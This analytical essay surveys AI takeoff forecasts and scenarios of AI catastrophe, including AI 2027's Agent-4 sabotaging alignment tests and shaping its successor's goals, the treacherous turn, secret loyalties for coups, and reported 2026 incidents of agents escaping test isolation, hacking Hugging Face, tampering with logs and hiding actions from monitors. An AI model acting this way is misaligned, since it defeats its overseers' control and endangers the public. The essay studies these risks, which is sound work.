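Kwa assumes that the share of work AI automates follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Going from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. In the middle of that range, going from 50% to 99% takes about 500,000 times as much, which is five years of growth at 13-fold a year. Kwa starts with AI doing 25% to 50% of the work in January 2026 and assumes that growth in staff and compute slows after 2029. His median date for 99% automation is about 2032.

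Several of Kwa's assumptions make this forecast cautious. In his model, AI never does all of the research, its research taste never exceeds that of humans, and fast progress on some tasks cannot compensate for slow progress on others. Even so, most simulations produce 300 to 3,000 times as much research by 2035. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

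That conclusion is too strong, because Kwa's test of the inputs does not measure how much the rate of algorithmic progress matters. He fixes that rate at fivefold a year in January 2026, although he names its measurement as one of the two main uncertainties. If algorithmic efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year instead, as Tadepalli estimates, effective compute would grow 6.5-fold a year and the five-year stretch would take seven years.

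Kwa also cannot test the model against past data, because AI did very little AI research before 2025. But his forecast shows that a date in the early 2030s does not depend on a sudden leap in time horizons or research taste.

### How the forecasts changed in 2026

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts for the automated coder twice by August:

| Forecast published | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
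|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues shortened their estimates of the horizon's doubling time, previously 5.5 months, and Kokotajlo lowered the horizon he required of an automated coder. They cited METR's revised measurements and strong results from new models, and noted that Anthropic's coding product was earning over $2.5 billion a year only nine months after its release.

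The August update addressed part of Kwa's objection by adding two other ways to set the compute requirement. One extrapolates how much AI speeds up coding, and the other extrapolates revenue. All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which increased his confidence. However, the methods are not fully independent, because he chose the inputs for all of them. The AI Futures Project also acknowledges that its forecasters may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

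The ranges remained very wide. According to Lifland and colleagues, Lifland's 80% interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070, while Kokotajlo's ended in April 2030. From August, the group assumed in its forecasts that progress would be as fast as technically feasible, so the forecasts no longer allowed for governments or companies slowing it down.

Another change in August made very fast takeoffs less likely. The model now simulates the training run a company needs before a better algorithm produces a better AI system. The earlier version applied software improvements immediately, a simplification Ord criticises in continuous models.

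### The surprise in November

METR then guessed, in its report on Anthropic, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the near doubling in the pace of progress. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive of the three, there was less than a 4% chance of reaching that figure by November 2026.

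They kept the model but looked only at runs that matched the new estimate. In those runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Requiring the runs to also match an estimate of 1.2 for May 2026 moved the date later, because it ruled out many runs with very steep growth. Several simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. One assumed that research taste would keep improving at its recent pace without accelerating, and it still reached the milestone in 2027.

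The filtered result deserves little weight. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. If the speed-up were 1.3, 80% of the increase would mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of only 1.24. Selecting the few runs that reach 1.7 favours extreme inputs, which then determine the rest of the forecast. A method that allowed for measurement error would move the date less. Lifland and colleagues also looked into why their model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusion.

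Some of the surprise was avoidable, because Anthropic had reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times about six weeks earlier, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The size of the effect remains uncertain even inside Anthropic. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

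In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues against inferring a date for superintelligence from the report, because more compute for experiments is a likely cause of the acceleration at Anthropic. If so, AI labour caused less of that acceleration, and the loop is weaker than the 1.7 figure implies.

His other objection concerns what happens after AI research is automated. In the AI Futures Model, AI that matches top experts in every field is just one more milestone for automated researchers to reach. Someone who thinks progress in other fields will have to wait for new data has no reason to accept this assumption, and METR's report contains no evidence about it. The AI Futures Project describes its conversion from research ability to general ability as very rough. The objection applies less to the date for a superhuman AI researcher, which doesn't depend on that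 conversion.

### Grading *AI 2027* against events

The scenario can be checked more directly because it contains dated predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared its numbers with events and found that progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%. If progress continued at the 65% pace, the scenario's takeoff, from automated coding to superintelligence, would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029.

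More data raised the estimate to about 75% in July, and the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70% to 90% in August. By November, if METR's estimate is right, the acceleration caused by AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

The scenario's description of early 2026, when AI would automate much of coding, was close to what happened. Its account of mid-2026 was less accurate. China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort, and AI companies had not reached the security level the scenario gave its fictional leading company. The largest numerical error was in its forecast of public attention to AI.

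These grades support the scenario's account of the approach to automation, but they test the takeoff much less. Most of the predictions checked so far concern trends that were already under way when the group wrote the scenario. A forecaster could get all of them right and still be wrong about how fast research speeds up once AI does it. The group also graded its own predictions, and the result depends on what it counts. Naam finds far slower progress on real research tasks at OpenAI than the scenario implies.

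### What the simulations add to judgement

The probabilities from both models depend partly on the inputs their authors chose. If Lifland had chosen a more optimistic range for how quickly research taste improves, the share of his runs with *b* below 1 would have been higher than 38%. The AI Futures Project says that only some of its inputs rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. The simulations therefore give anyone who rejects those guesses little reason to change their mind.

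The simulations show which conclusions depend on which guesses. When Davidson lowered his median estimate of the compute needed for human-level AI by five orders of magnitude, the median date moved from 2043 to 2034, but takeoff shortened only from 2.9 years to 1.7. So if the rest of his model is right, someone unsure about the compute requirement can be more confident that takeoff would take a few years than about when it would begin.

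A simulation can also show that someone's beliefs do not fit together. Davidson argues that three claims are hard to hold at once: that AI will earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before reaching human level, that human-level AI does not need an extremely large training run, and that human-level AI will arrive decades after AI reaches those earnings. Earnings on that scale would pay for far more chips and research, and AI would do some of the research. In his framework, developers would then complete the required run within about ten years. A forecaster who still expects decades has to give up one of the other claims or name an obstacle that the model leaves out, such as a shortage of data.

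## How a fast takeoff is expected to go wrong

The simulations estimate when a takeoff would happen and how fast it would be, but they don't model what the AI systems would try to do or how people would use them, so a forecast of catastrophe on a fast path needs assumptions about both. In the classic version, from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, catastrophe requires every step in a sequence to occur. An AI system acquires goals its developers did not intend, behaves well while it is weak, and improves faster than anyone can test it. It then gains enough power to dominate everyone else, and nobody can correct the mistake.

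### Unintended goals and good behaviour

Bostrom calls it "perverse instantiation" when a system satisfies the goal its developers stated but violates what they meant. In one of his examples, a system with the goal of making people smile paralyses their faces into permanent grins. Greater intelligence would not prevent this, because a superintelligent system could understand what its developers meant and still pursue what they specified. The example assumes that developers state a goal explicitly and that the system pursues it without limit.

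Today's developers shape a model's behaviour mostly through training, so *AI 2027* describes a different origin for bad goals. A fictional company, OpenBrain, trains its model Agent-3 to be helpful, harmless and honest, then trains it heavily to complete long tasks. Because the later training rewards results, the model's concept of honesty narrows until it no longer counts a convenient phrasing as a lie. Its successor, Agent-4, develops drives to write working code and to gain knowledge and power. This version assumes that training for success distorts the earlier training faster than developers can repair it. Real models have manipulated their grading systems during training, but that falls well short of a lasting drive for power.

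Bostrom called the next step the "treacherous turn". While a misaligned system is weak, its developers can retrain it or switch it off, so its best strategy is to behave as they wish. It acts on its own goals only when nobody can stop it. Passing a test would then be little evidence of alignment, since a misaligned system would pass too. For this to happen, the system must have goals that extend far beyond its current task, recognise when it is being tested, and keep up the pretence without making a mistake.

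In a fast takeoff, developers are less likely to catch an AI system in a failed attempt at deception and learn from it. On a gradual path, companies might spend years using systems that are capable enough to attempt deception but not to succeed. If a one-year takeoff consists of four generations, each nearly six times as capable as the last, there might be only one such system, or none.

### What self-improvement adds

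Ord gives four reasons why AI that builds its own successors would raise the risk. One is that it would probably speed up dangerous work more than protective work. If capability research ran ten times as fast, it would advance as far during a three-month safety evaluation as it previously did in two and a half years, and deliberation by company boards and legislatures would not speed up as much.

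Chan and colleagues estimate how much research people would have to oversee. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10^13 tokens, or fragments of text, a day. Models on one research benchmark produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the true number could be about ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models. The leading companies employ only thousands of researchers, so people could check very little of the work themselves.

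Protective work could also use AI labour, which weakens the argument in some fields. Chan and colleagues note that attack and defence in cybersecurity might both run at AI speed. They give biology as a harder case, where AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself while people have to make and administer each dose of vaccine.

Ord's next reason is that a single unaligned system could corrupt all the systems that follow it. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 does most of the research on its successor and designs it to serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain. To do this, Agent-4 has to give a new system the goals it intends, which its own developers failed to do. The scenario makes success plausible by giving Agent-4 300,000 copies that work at 60 times human speed. A misaligned system that could not control its successor's goals would have a reason to delay its own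 replacement, and Agent-4 does hold back on research that would lead to a successor it does not control.

Larger jumps between models would also leave society no chance to learn from weaker systems first. Finally, Ord worries that self-improvement would widen the gap between the leading system and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-takes-all outcome more likely.

Bostrom called the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one project to dominate the world. He thought a takeoff lasting days or weeks would probably produce one, because two projects were unlikely to go through it at the same time. *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a Situational Awareness essay on what would follow from automating AI research, also predicts that superintelligence will bring a decisive military advantage. Both arguments assume that the leader can turn better AI into physical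 or political power before its rivals catch up.

The mistake would then be permanent, because the system would resist correction and nobody else would have the power to force it to change. People might not notice when this happened. In the worse of the two endings of *AI 2027*, humans lose their last plausible chance of control at the end of 2027, but the AI does not attack until mid-2030. In between, disease and poverty decline and public trust in the AI grows.

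### The two endings of *AI 2027*

Both endings start from the same evidence. In autumn 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its performance on some alignment tasks, as if it had been devoting part of its ability to sabotaging them. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it often processes ideas about deception and takeover. Each finding could have an innocent explanation. A committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while a Chinese competitor, DeepCent, is only two months behind.

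In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain applies quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem, and Agent-4 builds Agent-5. Agent-5 gains influence mainly by being useful. It gives officials excellent advice, lobbies within the existing political system and uses competition with China to argue for wider deployment. In 2029 the American and Chinese AI systems negotiate a peace treaty that secretly serves their own goals, and their joint successor later kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

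In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory through which the copies of Agent-4 communicate, questions isolated copies and finds that their stories conflict. The company then shuts Agent-4 down and trains Safer-1, which has to reason in readable English. Agent-4 made AI research 70 times as fast, but Safer-1 makes it only 20 times as fast. Each month, OpenBrain therefore does about four fewer years of human-pace research than it would have with Agent-4, and its lead disappears. To make up for this, the government moves the chips of five trailing American companies to OpenBrain, which then has five times DeepCent's compute.

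That rescue depends on Agent-4 being bad at coordinating lies across isolated copies, and on its successors remaining understandable until they can help oversee more advanced systems. Even then, AI writes most of the safety tests for the first superintelligence, and the human team cannot be sure the tests are sound. AI 2027 describes the race ending as the most plausible continuation. The slowdown ending was designed to keep people in control, and AI 2027 says it is not a recommendation.

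The same starting evidence leads to opposite outcomes because two committee members vote differently. The scenario is therefore useful for working out which decisions matter, but it is not evidence that any step in it is likely. As a defence, *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* proposes giving individuals AI that runs on their own machines and is loyal to them. Kokotajlo replied that in the race ending nobody learns how to make AI loyal to anyone until it is too late. His reply answers the proposal only if aligning weaker systems is also very hard.

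### Seizing power with obedient AI

A takeoff could also end badly even if AI does exactly what it is told. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that AI could let a small group, or even one person, take over a country, including an established democracy. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies.

*AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators rely on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to cooperate. AI that surpassed top experts in strategy, weapons development and hacking could do much of the work these people do, so a ruler would need fewer of them. Leaders might replace staff with AI loyal only to them, or keep the most dangerous capabilities to themselves. Someone inside a company could also give an AI a secret loyalty that tests fail to detect, and order it to pass that loyalty on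 to its successors. A fast takeoff would make exclusive access more valuable, because a company's internal systems would be much further ahead of anything available to the public.

Successful alignment does not remove this danger and could increase it, because plotters need AI that reliably obeys them. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, a committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials controls an aligned superintelligence. Members can read each other's conversations with the AI, which makes it harder for one member to plot against the rest, but outsiders have to trust the committee.

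A participant in an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that a human coup would make it much easier for misaligned AI to seize power, because the plotters would have to entrust the coup to the AI and could not easily use other people to keep it in check.

Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing AI for secret loyalties, enforcing rules against misuse and giving several parties access to the most advanced systems. Governments should also buy AI for critical functions from more than one supplier. However, wider access gives more people dangerous capabilities. Training AI to refuse illegal orders avoids that risk, but it would not stop a leader who could change the law or the training.

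### The warning of September 2026

Chan and colleagues treat loss of control to AI and seizure of power by people as separate results of an intelligence explosion. Their paper carries unusual weight because its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, as well as OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They claim that an explosion driven by software alone is possible and that AI could automate most AI research within a few years. They do not claim that an explosion is certain or that it would necessarily end in catastrophe.

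Their main evidence on oversight is an incident from earlier in 2026, when OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents a set of hacking tests to complete in isolation from each other. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had behaved in ways that outside evaluators would consider problematic, mostly without known harm. Such cases show that agents can escape their test environments and try to hide the evidence, but they are much weaker evidence that agents have the long-term goals a treacherous turn requires.

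The paper asks governments to do three things before an explosion starts:

- **Find out what is happening.** Companies would report how much of their research AI does, how fast AI is improving, and how they divide spending between people, experiments and AI labour. Independent auditors could work inside the companies, as resident inspectors do at American nuclear plants.
- **Prepare to slow it down.** Options include limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period, isolated networks for risky research, and ways to pause particular work in data centres. Countries would also develop methods for verifying an international agreement.
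- **Prepare society.** Governments would write emergency plans, fund medical defences and make sure that courts, legislatures and citizens can also use advanced AI.

Reporting is the easiest of these measures to justify, because it would help even if no intelligence explosion occurred. It could supply the data on research spending that economists need to estimate the strength of the feedback loop. Limits on capability would be more burdensome and could be abused. Chan and colleagues warn that a government might slow every company except one it favoured.

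Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the AI Futures Project's July plan for a verified slowdown by the United States and China, which would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

### Doubts about explosive growth

The case for preparing in advance is weaker if AI cannot improve itself that quickly. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that the usual accounts rest on implausible assumptions about growth. Ideas become harder to find as a field advances. For example, doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Slow steps can hold back an entire process, and hardware eventually meets physical limits. Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance,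 as in chess.

The growth equation already includes the rising difficulty of finding ideas, and the available estimates of the returns to research fall on both sides of the threshold for acceleration. Thorstad's general argument therefore cannot settle the question, although it is a good reason to require direct evidence. Whether a gain counts as linear also depends on the scale. For example, every additional 400 points on the chess Elo scale multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in odds.

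Thorstad argues against the claim that AI will quickly become many times more intelligent than people, but a catastrophe might require much less than that. A system that was better than every expert at AI research, hacking and political strategy could be very dangerous without going far beyond human ability in anything else.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, accepts superintelligence for the sake of argument and questions what it could do in days or weeks. If the system lacks knowledge it needs to build a new weapon, it has to run physical experiments, and intelligence does not make a cell culture grow faster. He models research as choosing which hypothesis to test next:

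*speed-up = (p + (1−p) × r) ÷ (q + (1−q) × r)*

Here *p* is the chance that the superintelligent system identifies the best available hypothesis, *q* is the same chance for an ordinary researcher, and *r* is the share of hypotheses worth testing. The rest of the time, each picks a hypothesis at random. With *p* at 0.9 and *q* at 0.1, the system finds useful results 1.7 times as fast if half the hypotheses are worth testing, and 4.8 times as fast if a tenth are. At these values of *p* and *q*, the speed-up cannot exceed 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or nine times.

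The ceiling depends mostly on the value of *q* chosen for human researchers. If *q* were 0.0009, the ceiling would be a thousandfold. The model also assumes that each test takes a fixed time, but a superintelligent system might design experiments that answer several questions at once.

Luuk's objection weakens the case for a takeover within days more than the case for the one in *AI 2027*, where AI has more than two years to build factories and robots. He also accepts that physical delays offer little protection against purely digital attacks. Requiring human authorisation helps against those attacks, and in his simulations it cut the superintelligent system's advantage in digital work from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold. But in *AI 2027*, officials keep giving Agent-5 permission, so it does not need to defeat such barriers.

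### Whether a lead would last

The history of the AI industry gives little support to the idea of a lasting lead. Epoch AI counted 17 changes of the leading model between February 2024 and June 2026, or about one every seven weeks. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months. The AI Futures Project has also moved away from scenarios with a single dominant company. In its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the leading company, OpenBrain, has two American rivals only one month behind it.

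These figures describe an industry in which AI has not yet sped up research very much. The usual reply, which Ord and Chan and colleagues both make, is that an explosion could turn a small lead in time into a large gap in capability. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency normally doubles every four months, and that a rival follows exactly the same path seven weeks behind:

| Pace of progress | Doublings in seven weeks | Leader's advantage in efficiency |
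|---|---|---|
| Today's | 0.4 | 1.3 times |
| 10 times today's | 4 | 16 times |
| 25 times today's | 10 | about 1,000 times |

The fastest pace is the one *AI 2027* assigns to a superhuman AI researcher. Davidson's best guess for the whole takeoff is a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute, so a thousandfold advantage would cover three-quarters of it on a logarithmic scale. A 16-fold advantage would equal about 18 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

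So frequent changes at the top do not rule out a decisive lead. But the leader would have only a short time to use it, because in this example the rival reaches the same capability seven weeks later, however large the gap in capability has become. Seven weeks is too short to build a robot army, and probably too short to develop a new weapon that needs physical testing. The leader would have to rely on a faster method, such as sabotaging its rivals' research. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, American cyberattacks slow China's progress by 40%, which lets the lead in time grow as well.

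## How a gradual takeoff is expected to go wrong

On a gradual path, rivals have time to catch up, so no company or AI system is likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Developers can also test many generations of models and correct mistakes from one generation to the next. Some researchers still expect people to lose control on this path. The failures they describe involve many systems and institutions at once, and people may keep getting richer while these failures happen.

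### Getting what can be measured

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano argues that an AI catastrophe will probably not begin with one powerful system taking its creators by surprise. Its first half starts from a limit of machine learning. Developers can train a system by trial and error on any goal that is easy to measure over a short time, such as persuading Bob to vote for Alice. Training a system to help Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants is much harder, because nobody can score the answer.

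Suppose a police force uses AI to reduce reported crime. At first the AI improves patrols, and fewer crimes happen. Once those gains run out, the easiest way to lower reported crime may be to discourage victims from reporting. Officials can choose a better measure, but as the AI's methods become more complicated, officials need another AI to check those methods, and developers also have to train that AI on something measurable. Christiano expects the same problem in companies, where pursuing profit eventually means manipulating customers and capturing regulators.

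This outcome could happen without anyone intending it and without any AI system having a hostile plan. People lose the ability to correct course once their reasoning can no longer compete with strategies that AI has refined by trial and error. Christiano doubts that people would agree on when this had happened, since the economy would still be growing. A country that slowed down while others did not would fall behind economically and militarily.

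The claim that corrections will fall behind is the least certain step in the argument. AI could also help people measure what they care about, for example by interviewing every resident about crime instead of counting reports. That depends partly on whether the people who pay for the AI want to know the results.

### Influence-seeking systems and correlated failure

The second half of the essay is about AI systems that try to gain influence. Developers keep the systems that score well in training and give them more to do, so a system seeking influence has a reason to score well. Christiano thinks influence-seeking could be common, because influence is useful for many different goals and the goal developers intend is a narrow target. But he notes that training changes a system gradually, so it might learn roughly the right goals before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve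 its score. He does not know how often each outcome would happen.

The systems then behave much as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, but there are many of them, spread across the economy. They make money for their owners and give advice that seems reasonable. Occasionally one fails badly; for example, an automated company might disappear with its customers' money. People understand the general danger but cannot tell how large it is, and precautions are expensive. If people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to pay for a thorough solution.

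Correction fails once society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together. Before that point, a system that misbehaves loses influence, but afterwards it may gain some. Christiano expects such a widespread failure to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems fail and make the shock worse, which pushes other systems into conditions they were not trained for. It could also happen quietly. Military leaders might give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it.

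Similar systems make such a cascade more likely. If three independent AI checkers each miss 10% of dangerous errors, all three miss a given error 0.1% of the time. If they share the same blind spot, all three miss it 10% of the time. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* adds that an operator could mistake the shared error for confirmation, because every system confidently reaches the same answer.

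Correlated failures can happen even if AI systems don't seek influence. Companies can reduce the risk of these failures now by using different models to check each other, even if Christiano is wrong about what goals the systems will have. Permanent loss of control depends much more on those goals, because systems that merely broke down would not resist being replaced.

### Competing companies that nobody can stop

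The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a failure driven by competition in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his main story, software companies sell an assistant that automates management. Businesses that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with each other, in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing, until together they can operate without outside input. Critch calls this network the "production web".

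Each company aims, roughly, to maximise production in its own industry. People receive cheap goods, and workers who lose their jobs receive generous retirement packages, so harm is hard to prove in court. Countries with loose rules attract the companies and their economies boom, which pushes stricter countries to relax their own rules. The companies eventually use up resources that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water.

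Critch then varies the details. In one version the software replaces engineers before managers, and in another the banks automate instead of being bypassed. The ending stays the same because companies that remove slow human decisions outcompete those that don't. He calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that continues regardless of who carries out each step. Shutting down one company or correcting one AI system would not stop it, because a competitor would take over the work. Correction fails when the companies' facilities are too widespread, too well defended and too necessary for daily life to shut down. In one version, a government could close them only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

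Aligning each company's AI with its shareholders would not be enough to prevent the harm in Critch's story. Such a company could be just as automated and efficient as its rivals, and its shareholders would not want it to destroy their drinking water. But as with ordinary pollution, they would keep the profit from their own company while sharing the damage with everyone else. The usual remedy for pollution is regulation, so the story depends on regulation failing in every country that matters.

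This account depends less on speed than Bostrom's does. Critch also describes a version in which automated organisations transform the economy in little more than a year. In another, two countries' automated defences turn a false alarm into a war that kills everyone. He notes that a slow war would give people more chances to make peace. A slow production web would also leave more time to regulate, but competition would still push companies and governments in the same direction.

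### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument from companies to all of society. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company. These systems also need people's work, which gives them an incentive to keep people healthy, educated and cooperative even when nobody is steering. AI that does the work better and more cheaply would remove that incentive and weaken people's ability to steer.

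In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. Suppose the economy grows tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, while labour's share falls from 60% to 10%. Workers' income rises from 60 to 100, so they are two-thirds richer, but companies have much less reason to produce what workers want because their share of income is so much smaller. If the price of land has risen tenfold with the economy, workers' income buys a sixth as much land as before. Kulveit and colleagues call this loss of influence amid rising wealth "relative disempowerment". In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to meet even their basic needs.

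States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Governments that live on oil revenue are often less responsive to their citizens, and a government that lived on taxes from AI companies could do the same. Such a government would also need fewer soldiers and police officers, as in the coups that Davidson and colleagues warn of. In culture, an ideology that ruins its followers has usually died out with them, but one that AI systems spread among themselves would not need human followers.

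Attempts to repair one of these systems can weaken another. If a government taxes AI and pays everyone an income, people can still buy what they need, but they then rely for income on a government that no longer needs them. Companies that profit from replacing workers can also spend some of that profit on lobbying against restrictions.

As in the first half of Christiano's essay, no one acts maliciously. Each manager, voter and official makes a choice that seems sensible, and every AI system may do exactly what its user asks. People can no longer reverse the process once they control too few resources or institutions, which could happen years before anyone notices. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this, and that aligning individual AI systems would not be enough.

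The comparison with oil states supports a weaker conclusion than permanent disempowerment. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards, which suggests that strong institutions can outlast a government's need for its citizens' taxes. However, Norway still needs people to run its economy and staff its army, and there is no example of a country where that need has disappeared as well.

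### The case that AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise that people will hand over control in this way. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without escaping human control. They expect AI's effects to unfold over decades and existing institutions to cope. The main dangers they see are accidents, misuse and inequality.

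Narayanan and Kapoor separate invention, innovation and diffusion, each of which moves at its own pace. In Narayanan's slides on the paper, a language model is an invention and a code editor built on it is an innovation. Diffusion follows when people adopt the product and organisations adapt to it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, adoption trails technical ability by decades because of regulation and the time organisations need to change. A hospital can't replace its doctors as soon as a model passes a medical exam, and passing is weak evidence that the model would be useful on a ward.

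They therefore favour different policies, aimed at reducing uncertainty and building society's resilience, meaning its ability to absorb and recover from harm. They warn that drastic measures to control superintelligence would make things worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. For example, limiting advanced AI to a few licensed companies could increase inequality and leave everyone dependent on those companies' security.

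Slow adoption is a strong objection to forecasts that AI will run the economy within months of reaching human level, but a weaker one to gradual disempowerment, which could happen one adoption decision at a time. Against that scenario, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also depends on institutions adapting in ways that keep people in charge, and competition may reward those that don't. In a reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but argues that AI may still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology.

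Slow diffusion also offers little protection against a system that causes harm before its release. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during an internal test, without any outside organisation having to adopt them first.

### How people responded to warnings in 2026

A gradual path is safer only if people act on the warnings it gives them. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment underestimate this response. He objects that they include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it down, so society drifts towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects the belief that powerful AI is coming to provoke movements, counter-movements and conflict before the AI arrives, much as a rumour can start a run on a healthy bank. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance,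 but they expect those who resist to lose out to those who don't.

Events in 2026 support Jedlička's view that people react. In September, a research model at OpenAI used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, blocked internet access and resumed training on 1 October. It also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

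These responses came quickly, but the pause lasted less than a month. By November a newer version of the shelved model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was one of the two leading models on Epoch's index. Outsiders also had limited ways to check the fixes. METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

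The warnings also changed what the companies were willing to say in public. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for slower growth in AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that he cited AI's growing role in AI research and the attack on Hugging Face, which had caused little tangible damage. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

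On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training, the long first stage of training, for its next flagship model from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, and would extend the delay if progress on security was unsatisfactory in January. Smaller-scale research continued, which would make up for some of the lost time.

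If algorithmic efficiency doubles every four months, six weeks is about a third of the doubling time. Anthropic could still lose its position in that time, since the leading model has changed about every seven weeks. This counts against the strongest form of Critch's argument, in which competition prevents any company from slowing down.

But the delay may have hurt Anthropic less than it seems. Its share price rose 16% on the day of the announcement, according to UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, the Chinese version of the article. A broker rated the company favourably and a stock index added it on the same day, so the cause of the rise is unclear. The article also reports Semafor editor Reed Albergotti's argument that slowing down benefits AI companies financially, because each new model costs far more than the last. A short delay by a rich company is therefore weak evidence that companies would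 give up a lasting advantage.

### From voluntary pauses to rules

Amodei thinks voluntary measures are insufficient. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes principles for US federal law. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* lists five: mandatory risk assessments, independent tests that can block a dangerous model, outside evaluators working inside companies, a waiting period before a new model helps build its successor, and powers to stop models that pass set capability thresholds without matching safeguards.

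The waiting period directly slows the feedback loop. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, and Amodei suggests that a law start with 60 to 90 days. If each generation of AI takes three months to build the next, ten generations take 30 months without a wait, about 35 months with a 14-day wait, and about 60 months with a 90-day wait. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait.

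OpenAI's leaders responded the same day by proposing to limit how far AI may surpass human intelligence. A company would have to demonstrate reliable safeguards before moving to each new level of capability, starting with proof that people can monitor and understand what the model is doing. UA.News points out that OpenAI's leaders did not specify the government's role or any penalty for breaking the rules. They suggested text-prediction accuracy as one measure of a model's intelligence, but OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that companies calculate it differently.

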